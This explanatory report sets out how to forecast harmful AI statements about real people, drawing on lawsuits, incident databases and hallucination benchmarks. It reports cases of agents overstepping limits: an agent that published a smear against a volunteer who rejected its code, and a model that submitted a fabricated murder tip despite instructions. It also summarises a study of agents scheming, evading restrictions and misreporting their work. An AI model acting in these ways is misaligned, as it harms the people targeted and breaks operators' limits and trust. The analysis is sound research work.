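# Forecasting how many harmful statements AI systems make about people

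## Three sources of harmful AI statements about people

AI systems can harm real people with false accusations in answers, smears in blog posts, or fake photographs. Such statements come from three sources. An AI system may invent a falsehood while answering an ordinary question, a user may tell it to attack someone, or a system working on its own may attack a person who blocks its task. The number of statements from each source grows with a different factor, so forecasters have to estimate the three separately before adding or comparing them.

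All three sources rely on a language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a model plus a chat window where a person types a question and reads an answer. An AI search summary is the short text that a search engine shows above its list of links. The engine fetches web pages on the topic and the model condenses them, so a false claim in the summary may be made up by the model or copied from a page.

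An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can take actions such as posting, sending emails or changing code. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and should be accountable for it. Agents work with limited human oversight, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this gives people less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

### Definitions

A *confabulated statement* is a false claim about a real person that a model produces without anyone intending it. The usual word in the field is hallucination. An invented example:

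A parent asks a chatbot whether a local swimming coach has good reviews. The answer includes a false claim that the coach was suspended for misconduct.

Real cases go back to the first months of ChatGPT. Prakash (2023) reported in April that Brian Hood, the mayor of a small Australian town, was considering suing OpenAI because the chatbot had falsely accused him of bribery. Lawyers now have a name for the problem, and *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) applies it to Hood's case and several later ones.

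An *instructed attack* is a harmful statement about a person that a user or operator told the system to make. Again invented:

> A man asks a chatbot for twenty reviews that accuse his former business partner of theft.
> The chatbot writes them, and he posts them under twenty names.

A harmful statement can also be an image. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a class action filed against the AI company xAI in January 2026. The plaintiffs argue that sexualised AI images defame the people they show because viewers may mistake the images for real photographs.

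*Instrumental targeting* means that an agent acts against a person, uninstructed, because that person stands between it and its goal. The attack is a means of finishing the task. For instance:

> An agent is assigned to get a new museum into an online encyclopedia, but a volunteer editor rejects the entry. The agent then publishes an article accusing the editor of taking money from a rival museum.

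Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected an agent's code for the plotting library matplotlib. He recounts it in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies AI risks in general in a similar way. Misuse occurs when a user instructs a system to cause harm, misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes when it causes harm without realising it. The paper adds a fourth area, structural risks, for harms that arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. Instructed attacks are a kind of misuse, instrumental targeting is a kind of misalignment, and confabulated statements appear to be mistakes.

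The last match is only approximate, however, because Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" to cover any harm whose cause one could in principle predict from the system or its training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much hallucination to training that rewards guessing. That is a predictable cause, so many confabulated statements would arguably count as misalignment. The DeepMind map also groups harms that call for similar safeguards, whereas a forecaster needs groups whose numbers rise and fall together. The numbers move together because of the way each source arrives at its victims.

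### Victim selection

A model can confabulate a harmful statement about anyone a user asks about, without anyone having chosen that person as a target. The risk per question is higher for people who appear little in a model's training data, such as a small-town dentist, than for a head of state, because models tend to guess at facts that occur only once in that data.

Two court cases complicate this picture. In the first, as Quinn Emanuel relate, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving a gun-rights group, and the answer named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had invented the accusation. Because the journalist had asked about a document, counting only questions about people would miss victims like Walters. A forecast should instead count all texts in which a system writes about a person, whatever the question was.

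The second case concerns Robby Starbuck, a well-known activist. According to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*, he sued Google in October 2025 over false claims from its chatbot, including made-up criminal records. Fame evidently does not protect a person completely, and users ask about famous people far more often. As a hypothetical example, suppose a celebrity is the subject of a million answers a year, of which 0.01% contain a harmful falsehood, and a dentist is the subject of 200 answers, of which 5% do. The dentist's risk per answer is 500 times higher, but the chatbot still gives 100 harmful false answers a year about the celebrity and only 10 about the dentist.

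In an instructed attack, the attacker chooses the target, who might be a former partner, a business rival, a teacher or a politician. How much the model knows about the target hardly matters, since the attacker can supply the details. The number of attacks depends on how many people want to hurt someone and how many attacks each of them requests. Shah and colleagues point out that automation lets a bad actor do without human helpers; one person can use a car as a weapon today, and may be able to use a fleet of them later. Smears can multiply in the same way even if the number of malicious people stays flat, since the attacker in the example above requested twenty reviews with one sentence.

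The victim of an agent's harmful statement is the person who refused it something. That points to people in gatekeeping roles, such as code reviewers, forum moderators, editors, or clerks who approve applications, whether or not they are famous or have enemies. Many obstacles, like a missing password or a broken link, give an agent nobody to target. The number of harmful statements therefore depends on how many agents are at work and how often each of them encounters a decision by an identifiable person. These encounters may grow faster than the number of agents, because a community flooded with poor contributions from agents may adopt rules against them, and each agent would then be refused more often.

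### Exposure and rate

The arithmetic for all three sources starts from one identity:

**volume = exposure × rate**

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harmful statement could arise, and rate is the probability that one such occasion produces one. In words, for each source:

- Volume of confabulated statements = texts in which an AI system writes about a real person × the probability that such a text contains an unintended and harmful falsehood about that person.
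- Volume of instructed attacks = harmful statements about people that users or operators request × the probability that the system produces what they request.
- Volume of instrumental targeting = occasions on which a person's decision blocks an agent × the probability that the agent then acts against that person without instruction.

The identity is simple, but the rate in it is an average, and this matters in practice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single output sampled for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. For n queries with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the expected number of bad outputs is the sum

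p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = n × (average p),

which is exposure times rate. The chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behaviour, a tester who tries 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it even once. The chance rises to about 63% over a million queries, and a billion queries should produce around 1,000 cases. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day, so a developer can find no cases in testing and still release a model that produces the behaviour regularly.

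In practice the probabilities are far from equal. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and they used this to extrapolate from small tests. When they predicted the riskiest query among 90,000 from a sample of 900, their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Those tests concerned instructions for making dangerous substances, and it is not known whether the method works as well for statements about people. The warning about averages still applies, because a tester who asks only about celebrities will measure a low rate that is wrong for everyone else.

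Exposure and rate can also move in opposite directions. The press release for the *International AI Safety Report*, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common, which is a claim about the rate. If the rate halves while people and programs request five times as many texts (again, assumed numbers), the volume still rises to two and a half times its original level.

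Instrumental targeting is the only source that requires agents, but it will not necessarily become the largest as they spread, because agents add to the other two as well. An agent that drafts emails, fills in forms and compiles background checks constantly writes about people and can confabulate in any of these texts. An attacker can also use an agent to run an entire smear campaign. Instrumental targeting could grow fastest from a very low start and remain the smallest of the three for years.

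Nobody has the counts needed to settle this directly. Bengio and colleagues find plenty of documented harm from AI-made content used for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe it is. There is even less evidence about agents. The researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) wrote in November that he expects both unintentional and directed harassment by agents to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

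### Mixed cases

Some incidents fit more than one definition. An agent wrote the post about Shambaugh in reaction to a refusal, and by his account the post also "presented hallucinated details as truth". Someone who sorted statements by their content would count it twice, once as targeting and once as confabulation, and the total would be too high.

Classifying each statement **by what caused the person to be targeted** avoids double counting. If a user or operator told the system to go after the person, the statement is an instructed attack, even if an agent carried it out and made up half the details. If nobody did, and an agent acted against the person for blocking its task, the statement is instrumental targeting. A false claim with neither cause is a confabulated statement. The post about Shambaugh therefore counts once, as instrumental targeting, if the agent's operator is telling the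 truth about not having ordered it. If an operator gives an agent a standing order to punish anyone who refuses it, the result is an instructed attack, even though the victim was an obstacle.

Shambaugh's story is a second test because two sources harmed him within days. Soon after the agent's post, according to The Shamblog, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI that fabricated quotes about the affair. 404 Media reported that the site withdrew the article. Assuming the reporter did not ask the AI to invent quotes, they are confabulated statements. Shambaugh was their victim because he was in the news and someone was writing about him, not because he had refused that AI system anything. The two events therefore belong in different columns.

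A harder case came from Philadelphia. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the AI company Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to complete tasks on random websites. One site was a police page about a real unsolved killing, with a form for witnesses. The model submitted a made-up eyewitness account, which Anthropic discovered in its own logs only in late September. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes AFP as reporting that the model's instructions ruled out entering personal data or submitting anything destructive. The case involved no attacker and no one who was in the agent's way. Any falsehood about a real person in such a tip is a confabulated statement, even though no human had asked a question. The exposure for confabulation therefore has to include the texts that agents write during their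 tasks, and a forecaster who counts only chatbot and search queries will set it too low.

The rule's weakness is that causes are harder to observe than words. Anyone can read a hostile post, but only the operator's logs can show who chose the target, and operators are often anonymous. An operator who ordered an attack also has a good reason to blame the agent. Counts that rely on operators' accounts will therefore tend to overstate instrumental targeting and understate instructed attacks.

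## Deciding what to count, and what existing counts miss

After sorting harmful statements by cause, forecasters still have to decide what to count. A simple tally gives a false answer that one person reads and forgets the same weight as a false accusation that makes someone lose a job. Published figures add another difficulty because they come from lawsuits, news stories and social media posts, where some kinds of statement are far more likely to appear than others.

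### Possible units

A forecaster could count any of the following:

- statements generated, meaning every harmful statement that an AI system produces
- statements read, with one count for each reader other than the subject
- statements believed, with one count for each reader who takes the claim to be true
- people harmed, however many statements each of them suffered
- harm weighted by severity, so that a lost job counts for more than an awkward conversation

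Defamation law works through similar steps. Under Delaware law, a plaintiff must allege, among other things, publication to a third party, that person's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury (Judge Adams, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). One reader can be enough for publication if the court treats the AI platform as the speaker, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026). *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Benesch, advises plaintiffs to prove that somebody saw the false statement, believed it and acted on it.

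The choice of unit can change which source looks largest. In this invented example, every number is an assumption:

> In one month, a chatbot gives 1,000 private answers that contain a harmful falsehood, each about a different person. For 200 of them, the only reader is the subject, who was looking up their own name. Each of the other 800 has one reader, who is not the subject. Half of these readers believe the answer, and one in 20 of those believers acts on it, for instance by rejecting a job application. In the same month, AI agents publish five blog posts, each attacking a different person who had refused an agent something. Each post has 2,000 readers, of whom 3% believe it. All five people suffer harm. Each of these harms gets a weight of 10 because the posts stay online, while a harm from a private answer gets a weight of 1.

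| Unit | Private chatbot answers | Public blog posts | Larger source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements generated | 1,000 | 5 | Chatbot answers |
| Statements read | 800 | 10,000 | Blog posts |
| Statements believed | 400 | 300 | Chatbot answers |
| People harmed | 20 | 5 | Chatbot answers |
| Harm weighted by severity | 20 | 50 | Blog posts |

The lead changes three times from top to bottom, and some of the margins are small. If 5% of the blog readers believed the posts instead of 3%, the posts would also lead on belief, 500 to 400.

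It is most practical to estimate the number of generated statements first. That number is exposure multiplied by the rate, which a tester can measure by collecting answers and checking them. Multiplying it by further factors, such as the average number of readers per statement, gives the counts in other units. Those factors are much harder to measure, so a forecast should state each one separately to let readers change any they disagree with.

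Other AI systems also read public posts. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked what would happen if a future employer had ChatGPT review his application and it found the agent's post. One public post can influence many later AI answers in this way, whereas a private answer is usually seen only by the person who asked for it.

Real cases seldom supply more than one or two of these numbers. Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google lists 22 false outputs between August and October 2025, four of which repeat the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. That makes 22 generated statements, a smaller number of distinct accusations, and one victim. The number of readers is unknown. The complaint describes two people who approached Starbuck about such claims, but it also alleges that false statements about him went to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google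 objected that Starbuck was relying on a chatbot that, by his own account, routinely misrepresents the truth about him. Adams let the case proceed, but her ruling doesn't establish that the figure is accurate, because at this stage Delaware judges take a plaintiff's factual allegations as true and ask only whether the claim could conceivably succeed.

Even the number of people harmed can be a matter of judgement. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) write that the agent's post materially harmed Shambaugh. Shambaugh called the attack on his reputation "ineffectual", though he thought it would work against the right person.

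### Walters v. OpenAI

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes a false statement about the radio host Mark Walters that its reader did not believe. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the same complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link. After several more attempts, it produced a summary anyway, stating that Walters was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled its money. Riehl knew within about an hour and a half that this was false.

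Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. ABA Journal reports that Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him on 19 May 2025. She had three separate grounds:

- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors, and Riehl had seen the chatbot make things up before.
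- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher would. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure he also had to show that OpenAI knew the claim was false or likely to be false, which is harder still.
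- **No damages.** Walters admitted under questioning that the statement had not harmed him.

The case has at least one generated statement and one reader under the units above, but no believer and no harm. It should count toward a forecast of generated statements but not toward a forecast of people harmed.

Walters does not show that readers generally see through such answers. Riehl was unusually hard to fool because he already had the complaint and sat on the foundation's board. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes his board seat and describes the lawsuit as so weak that it offers only limited guidance for later ones. Courts also disagree about warnings. ASIS International reports that a court in Munich found a disclaimer insufficient to protect Google.

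The solar company Wolf River Electric had a very different experience, if its allegations are right. Google's AI summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and according to Quinn Emanuel, customers then cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. These customers had no document of their own to check the claim against, and the summary displayed sources beside it. The share of readers who believe a false statement probably varies a lot with such circumstances, and two lawsuits are too few to estimate an average.

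### The tally of lawsuits

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh keeps a count of US lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output. His June 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, lists the 8th and 9th. Sergii Grybniak brought both, one against Google and one against X, over AI answers about a securities case against him. The US securities regulator had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register an offering, and he then settled without admitting anything. The AI answers stated that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. Volokh notes that earlier suits mostly concerned inventions, whereas these concern an exaggerated summary of real documents, a common complaint in libel cases against newspapers. Forecasters need to decide whether to count such exaggerations as confabulated statements. They fit the definition,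 since the claim is false and nobody intended it, but a tester who looks only for inventions will miss them.

Nine lawsuits is a tiny number compared with the billions of queries that AI models handle every day. Before a case can enter the tally, the victim has to find out about the statement, identify someone to sue, pay a lawyer and believe the case is winnable, which was hard to believe after Walters. The tally also excludes victims outside the United States, including the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the Indian news agency ANI, which sued OpenAI in Delhi over made-up content attributed to the agency. Disputes that companies settle before anyone files a claim aren't counted either.

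The need for a defendant matters most when comparing the sources. The victim of a false chatbot answer can sue the company that runs the chatbot. The victim of an instructed attack would more naturally sue the person who ordered it, and that case may look like ordinary libel even if an AI system wrote every word. The victim of an agent may have nobody to sue. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is impossible in practice. As long as operators remain anonymous, the tally will therefore consist mainly of confabulated statements, even if agents attack people every day.

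A single lawsuit can also cover a long series of statements, but it adds only one entry to the tally. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI summaries kept making false claims about him from May 2025 until at least late September 2026, including that he was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge let part of his case go ahead in September 2026. That decision and the Starbuck ruling in July could encourage other victims to sue, and the tally might then rise quickly even if what AI systems write doesn't change.

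### Databases that rely on news

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI, built from reports that people submit. It groups reports of the same event into one incident. The attack on Shambaugh, for example, is Incident 1373 and has six reports attached, so counting reports instead of incidents would count it six times.

Its more serious limitation is where the reports come from. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that such databases draw heavily, and sometimes exclusively, on news stories. Journalists prefer events that are new or emotive, involve a human story, or do obvious damage. They are therefore more likely to cover an agent that takes revenge on a volunteer than a chatbot that wrongly tells one user that a dentist lost her licence, which they usually never hear about. News also takes days to months to reach a database, so the latest months of any series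 will show too few incidents.

The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, groups news articles about an event and labels them with the help of AI, so it in effect counts news stories. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* covers the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, which documented nearly 700 separate cases. The monitor files the whole study as a single incident, supported by 15 articles from two days in March 2026. A researcher who searched the monitor for statements about people could not recover the individual cases from this entry. The automatic labels are also inconsistent. Although all 15 articles report on the same study, 14 are labelled "incident", for harm that has happened, and one is labelled "hazard", for harm that might happen.

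### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience study

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to avoid relying on news reports by going directly to users. They studied *scheming*, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share. They also included related behaviour that involved secrecy or unshared goals but not both, such as an agent openly defying an instruction.

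People who see an AI system misbehave often post a screenshot of the conversation on X. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with words for scheming or shock and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, which is the number of transcripts reported in the paper's abstract. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored 5 or more. After the researchers merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained for the period from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

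The scoring seems reasonable for a first attempt. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5, the lowest passing mark. The researchers give this score when the evidence is incomplete, the behaviour is minor or the post is not fully credible.

The study's best-known result is that the number of incidents it found rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Some of that increase could come from greater attention, since people who have read about scheming AI are more likely to notice it and post about it. To allow for this, the researchers also tracked the number of posts that passed the first filter, as a measure of how much people were discussing the subject. These rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449 a month. If more discussion had been the only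 change, the last month would have had about 111 incidents, but it had 2.9 times that many. General complaints about AI grew even less than discussion did, by a factor of 1.3.

The comparison is only a partial control, and it can err in either direction. Users may have learned to post better evidence, such as full transcripts, in which case more posts would pass the threshold even if AI systems behaved as before. Some of the growth in discussion must also have come from real incidents, so dividing by it removes part of the increase the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison also doesn't separate how many agents are in use from how often each one misbehaves. Several new agents and agent frameworks came out during those months, including OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh. More people running agents would produce more incidents even if each agent were as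 well behaved as before. The researchers list these explanations but do not choose among them.

A more basic problem for forecasting harmful statements about people is that the scoring instructions exclude ordinary hallucinations and behaviour that a user deliberately brought about. This removes almost all confabulated statements and instructed attacks. Of the three sources, only instrumental targeting is left, and there is very little of it. The attack on Shambaugh is the only incident that scored 8, and none scored 9. In the more than 20 other incidents the paper gives as examples, agents mostly deleted files, got around restrictions or lied to their own users about their work, none of which is a harmful statement about an outsider. When the researchers merged duplicates, they sorted incidents by type of action, such as deleting data or pushing code, but had no type for attacks on a person.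 The paper gives no total for such attacks, so the 4.9-fold increase does not measure the growth of instrumental targeting.

The method is also poorly suited to finding these attacks, because it depends on someone having a transcript and wanting to share it. The person an agent attacks normally has no transcript, and the operator, who may have one, has good reason not to share it. Shambaugh's case became known because the agent published its attack and he wrote about it. If the agent had instead sent the same accusations to his employer in a private email, the researchers would probably have found nothing.

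### Why raw counts cannot rank the sources

All of these counts fit one simple relation:

**recorded cases = true number × detection rate**

The detection rate is the share of real cases that end up in the count. It is below one for every count described here, so each count is a rough lower bound on the number of cases of the kind it covers. The bound is rough because some entries may be false. A plaintiff's allegations may fail in court, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some screenshots could be fakes despite their precautions.

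Comparing two sources of harmful statements requires the detection rate for each, and nobody knows either rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a database contains ten agent attacks and five false chatbot answers, and that journalists pick up half of all agent attacks but only one in 100,000 false answers. The true totals are then 20 agent attacks and 500,000 false answers, so false answers lead by 25,000 to one even though the database contains twice as many agent attacks. Now suppose instead that most agent attacks happen in private messages, and journalists pick up only one in 100,000 agent attacks too. The same fifteen entries would then imply a million agent attacks, twice the number of false answers.

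The first is probably closer to the truth at present, because news outlets report novel agent attacks but rarely cover routine false answers. Walters's case shows how much luck it can take for a private answer to come to light. He was a spokesman for the foundation, and the only person who read the accusation was on its board. If a stranger had asked the same question, Walters might never have heard about the accusation.

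Detection rates also change over time, so trends in recorded cases are as misleading as totals. The first attack by an agent on a volunteer drew worldwide attention that the thousandth will not get. If agent attacks rose from 20 a year to 1,000 while the share that journalists covered fell from a half to one in a hundred, a database based on news stories would record ten in both years. Counting the stories better would not fix this, so forecasters need samples in which someone checks every answer or every agent's actions, whether or not anybody complained. Otherwise they can't know how many cases they could have found.

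## How often AI answers make false claims about people

Forecasting confabulated statements requires a sample in which every answer has been checked, and several research groups and companies do this. The error rates they report range from about 1% to more than 80%, largely because they ask different kinds of questions and divide by different totals. Few of the tests concern people, and no published test appears to measure how many of the false claims would damage someone. Knowing why models invent facts helps a forecaster decide which of these rates to use.

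### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, one that can't be worked out from other facts. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur across millions of texts, but they can learn a birthday only from a text that states it. Einstein's birthday appears in so many texts that large models seldom get it wrong, while many other people's birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, or never.

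Kalai and colleagues predict how often a model will be wrong from the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species she saw only once. Turing's estimate is that her next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a species she has never seen. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern birthdays the text never mentioned. A model trained to imitate that text will still produce dates for those people, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

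The formal result sets a lower limit on the error rate, *err*:

**err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here *sr* is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once), *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. The limit holds with at least 99% probability.

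For birthdays, E is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With a singleton rate of 20%, an assumed billion training examples and δ = 0, the third term is also about half a point, and the model must get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points and this minimum drops to about 8%. With 10,000, the minimum falls below zero, so it places no constraint on the error rate.

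The result depends on several conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it.
- The training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real models, which learn from flawed text, to do worse.
- The questions people ask follow the same distribution as the training text. A forecaster can't count on this, since users may ask about private people far more often than the training text mentions them.
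- The model is well calibrated, so that the probabilities it assigns to its outputs roughly match how often such outputs occur in the training text.

The last condition usually holds for a base model, which has only learned to imitate text. Companies turn the base model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training, which can make it less well calibrated. A chatbot that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. The theorem therefore explains where the errors come from but doesn't set a minimum error rate for the chatbots people use.

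It also explains invented details better than invented accusations. The question "Did this dentist lose her licence?" has only one wrong answer, so E is 1, the second term is 2, and the limit disappears. The answer also isn't random, because very few dentists lose their licences and a model can learn that pattern. A false accusation usually needs a further cause, such as confusion with another person or a question that assumes wrongdoing.

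Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday therefore scores slightly higher on average (1/365 of a point) than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

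They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90% an error costs nine points, and guessing a birthday loses about nine points on average. The incentive argument is convincing as far as it goes, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much such scoring would reduce errors in a deployed chatbot.

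### People with little written about them

Most private individuals appear rarely in the training text. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, explains that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which makes it hard to reproduce details specific to any one of them. If the question gives little context, the model may invent attributes. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) also describes this invention and adds that when a model falsely reports a crime, it often makes up the details a real report would include, such as quotations from reputable news sources. An accusation against an unknown person can therefore look well sourced.

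Answers about obscure subjects are hard to test because the tester has to know the truth. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, avoided this problem by asking about things that do not exist, so any answer that describes them as real is wrong. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 invented terms and entities, such as a "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A separate model then judged whether each answer declined the question or treated the invention as real.

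The full test covered six fairly small models with downloadable weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B treated the invented entities as real in 7.3% of its answers, and Google's Gemma 3 12B did so in 73.3%. The average rate across the six models rose from 16.2% for questions about whether something existed to 33.4% for questions about what it meant. Google's newer Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the same pattern on a smaller set of invented entities, with rates of 9% and 31%.

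By analogy, "Why was this coach suspended?" should be riskier than "Was this coach ever suspended?". But this is a guess, because the invented names in PhantomBench are for events, places, creative works and technical terms, not people.

Jung and Gonen also checked whether invented concepts are a fair substitute for rare ones. They compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented concepts and about real concepts with at most 15 mentions in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the two rates had a correlation of 0.777. With common concepts in place of rare ones, the correlation was only 0.306. A model that answers questions about invented concepts will therefore probably answer questions about obscure subjects when it should decline. A forecaster can't use the correlation to work out how many of those answers are false, since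 an answer about a real but obscure subject may be right.

A model can make false claims even when it declines to answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals and found that 11 contained a false claim about something related. A tester who counts every refusal as harmless will miss these.

### Merging people with similar names

Many chatbots now base their answers on fetched web pages, as AI search summaries do. This method, called retrieval, removes much of the need to guess. Jung and Gonen observed that web search often helped commercial chatbots recognise that a concept did not exist, because the search found nothing.

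Models still make many errors when they can search the web. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran conversations from 950 starting questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and told models to cite a source for each factual claim. They then fetched the sources and checked whether these supported the claims, except in programming, where they judged each response as a whole. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, failed this check for about 60% of its claims without web search and about 30% with it. These figures are too high to use as error rates for ordinary questions, because the questions were deliberately hard and an unsupported claim can still be true. But they show that a model can have the right source and still attribute invented details to it.

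Retrieval also makes a model more likely to confuse people who share a name. A search for the name may return pages about several of them, and the model may combine them into one person. In Battle v. Microsoft, a technology expert sued over an AI answer that, according to *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), attributed to him the acts of a convicted terrorist also named Jeffrey Battle. The Munich injunction over Google's AI Overviews arose from a similar confusion between companies.

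An answer that mixes up two people with the same name can be false even if every sentence is true of one of them and links to a genuine news report. A checker like the one in HalluHard, which tests whether the cited source supports the claim, could pass the whole answer unless it also checked which Jeffrey Battle the source was about. Tests without web access miss this error because the model has no search results to mix up.

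Merging two people who share a name probably affects private people most. If a dentist has one web page and a convicted namesake has fifty news stories, most of the search results will be about the namesake. These errors may also be more damaging than claims the AI simply invents, since a crime is one of the few things that puts an otherwise unknown person in the news. No published rate is available for this kind of error, so a forecaster has to assume one or sample answers about people with common names.

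Models can confuse people even without a search. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, the model must decide whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may still pick Einstein, because his name and relativity occur together so often in its training text.

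On 2,925 such questions, eight model set-ups chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. The models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own, so more knowledge about each person would not have prevented those errors. The percentages do not apply to open-ended answers about a named person, because the test forces a choice between two names and uses deliberately confusing descriptions.

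### Reading a published hallucination rate

A "hallucination rate" can mean very different things. AA-Omniscience, a widely used test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a good example. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version has 6,000 difficult questions from business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models have no web access, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rate is then

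**hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)**

Correct answers do not appear in this fraction. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer *when it fails to give the right one*, whereas a forecast needs the share of all answers that are wrong:

**share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate**

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so the model gave false answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of 43%). A forecaster who took 86% as the chance of a false answer would overstate the number of errors by a factor of 2.3.

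The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The first four rows below come from Jackson and colleagues. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, which dropped questions that had become too easy. For the two models marked with an asterisk, the hallucination rate is calculated from the accuracy and the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

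| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus* | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2* | 79% | 57% | 12% |

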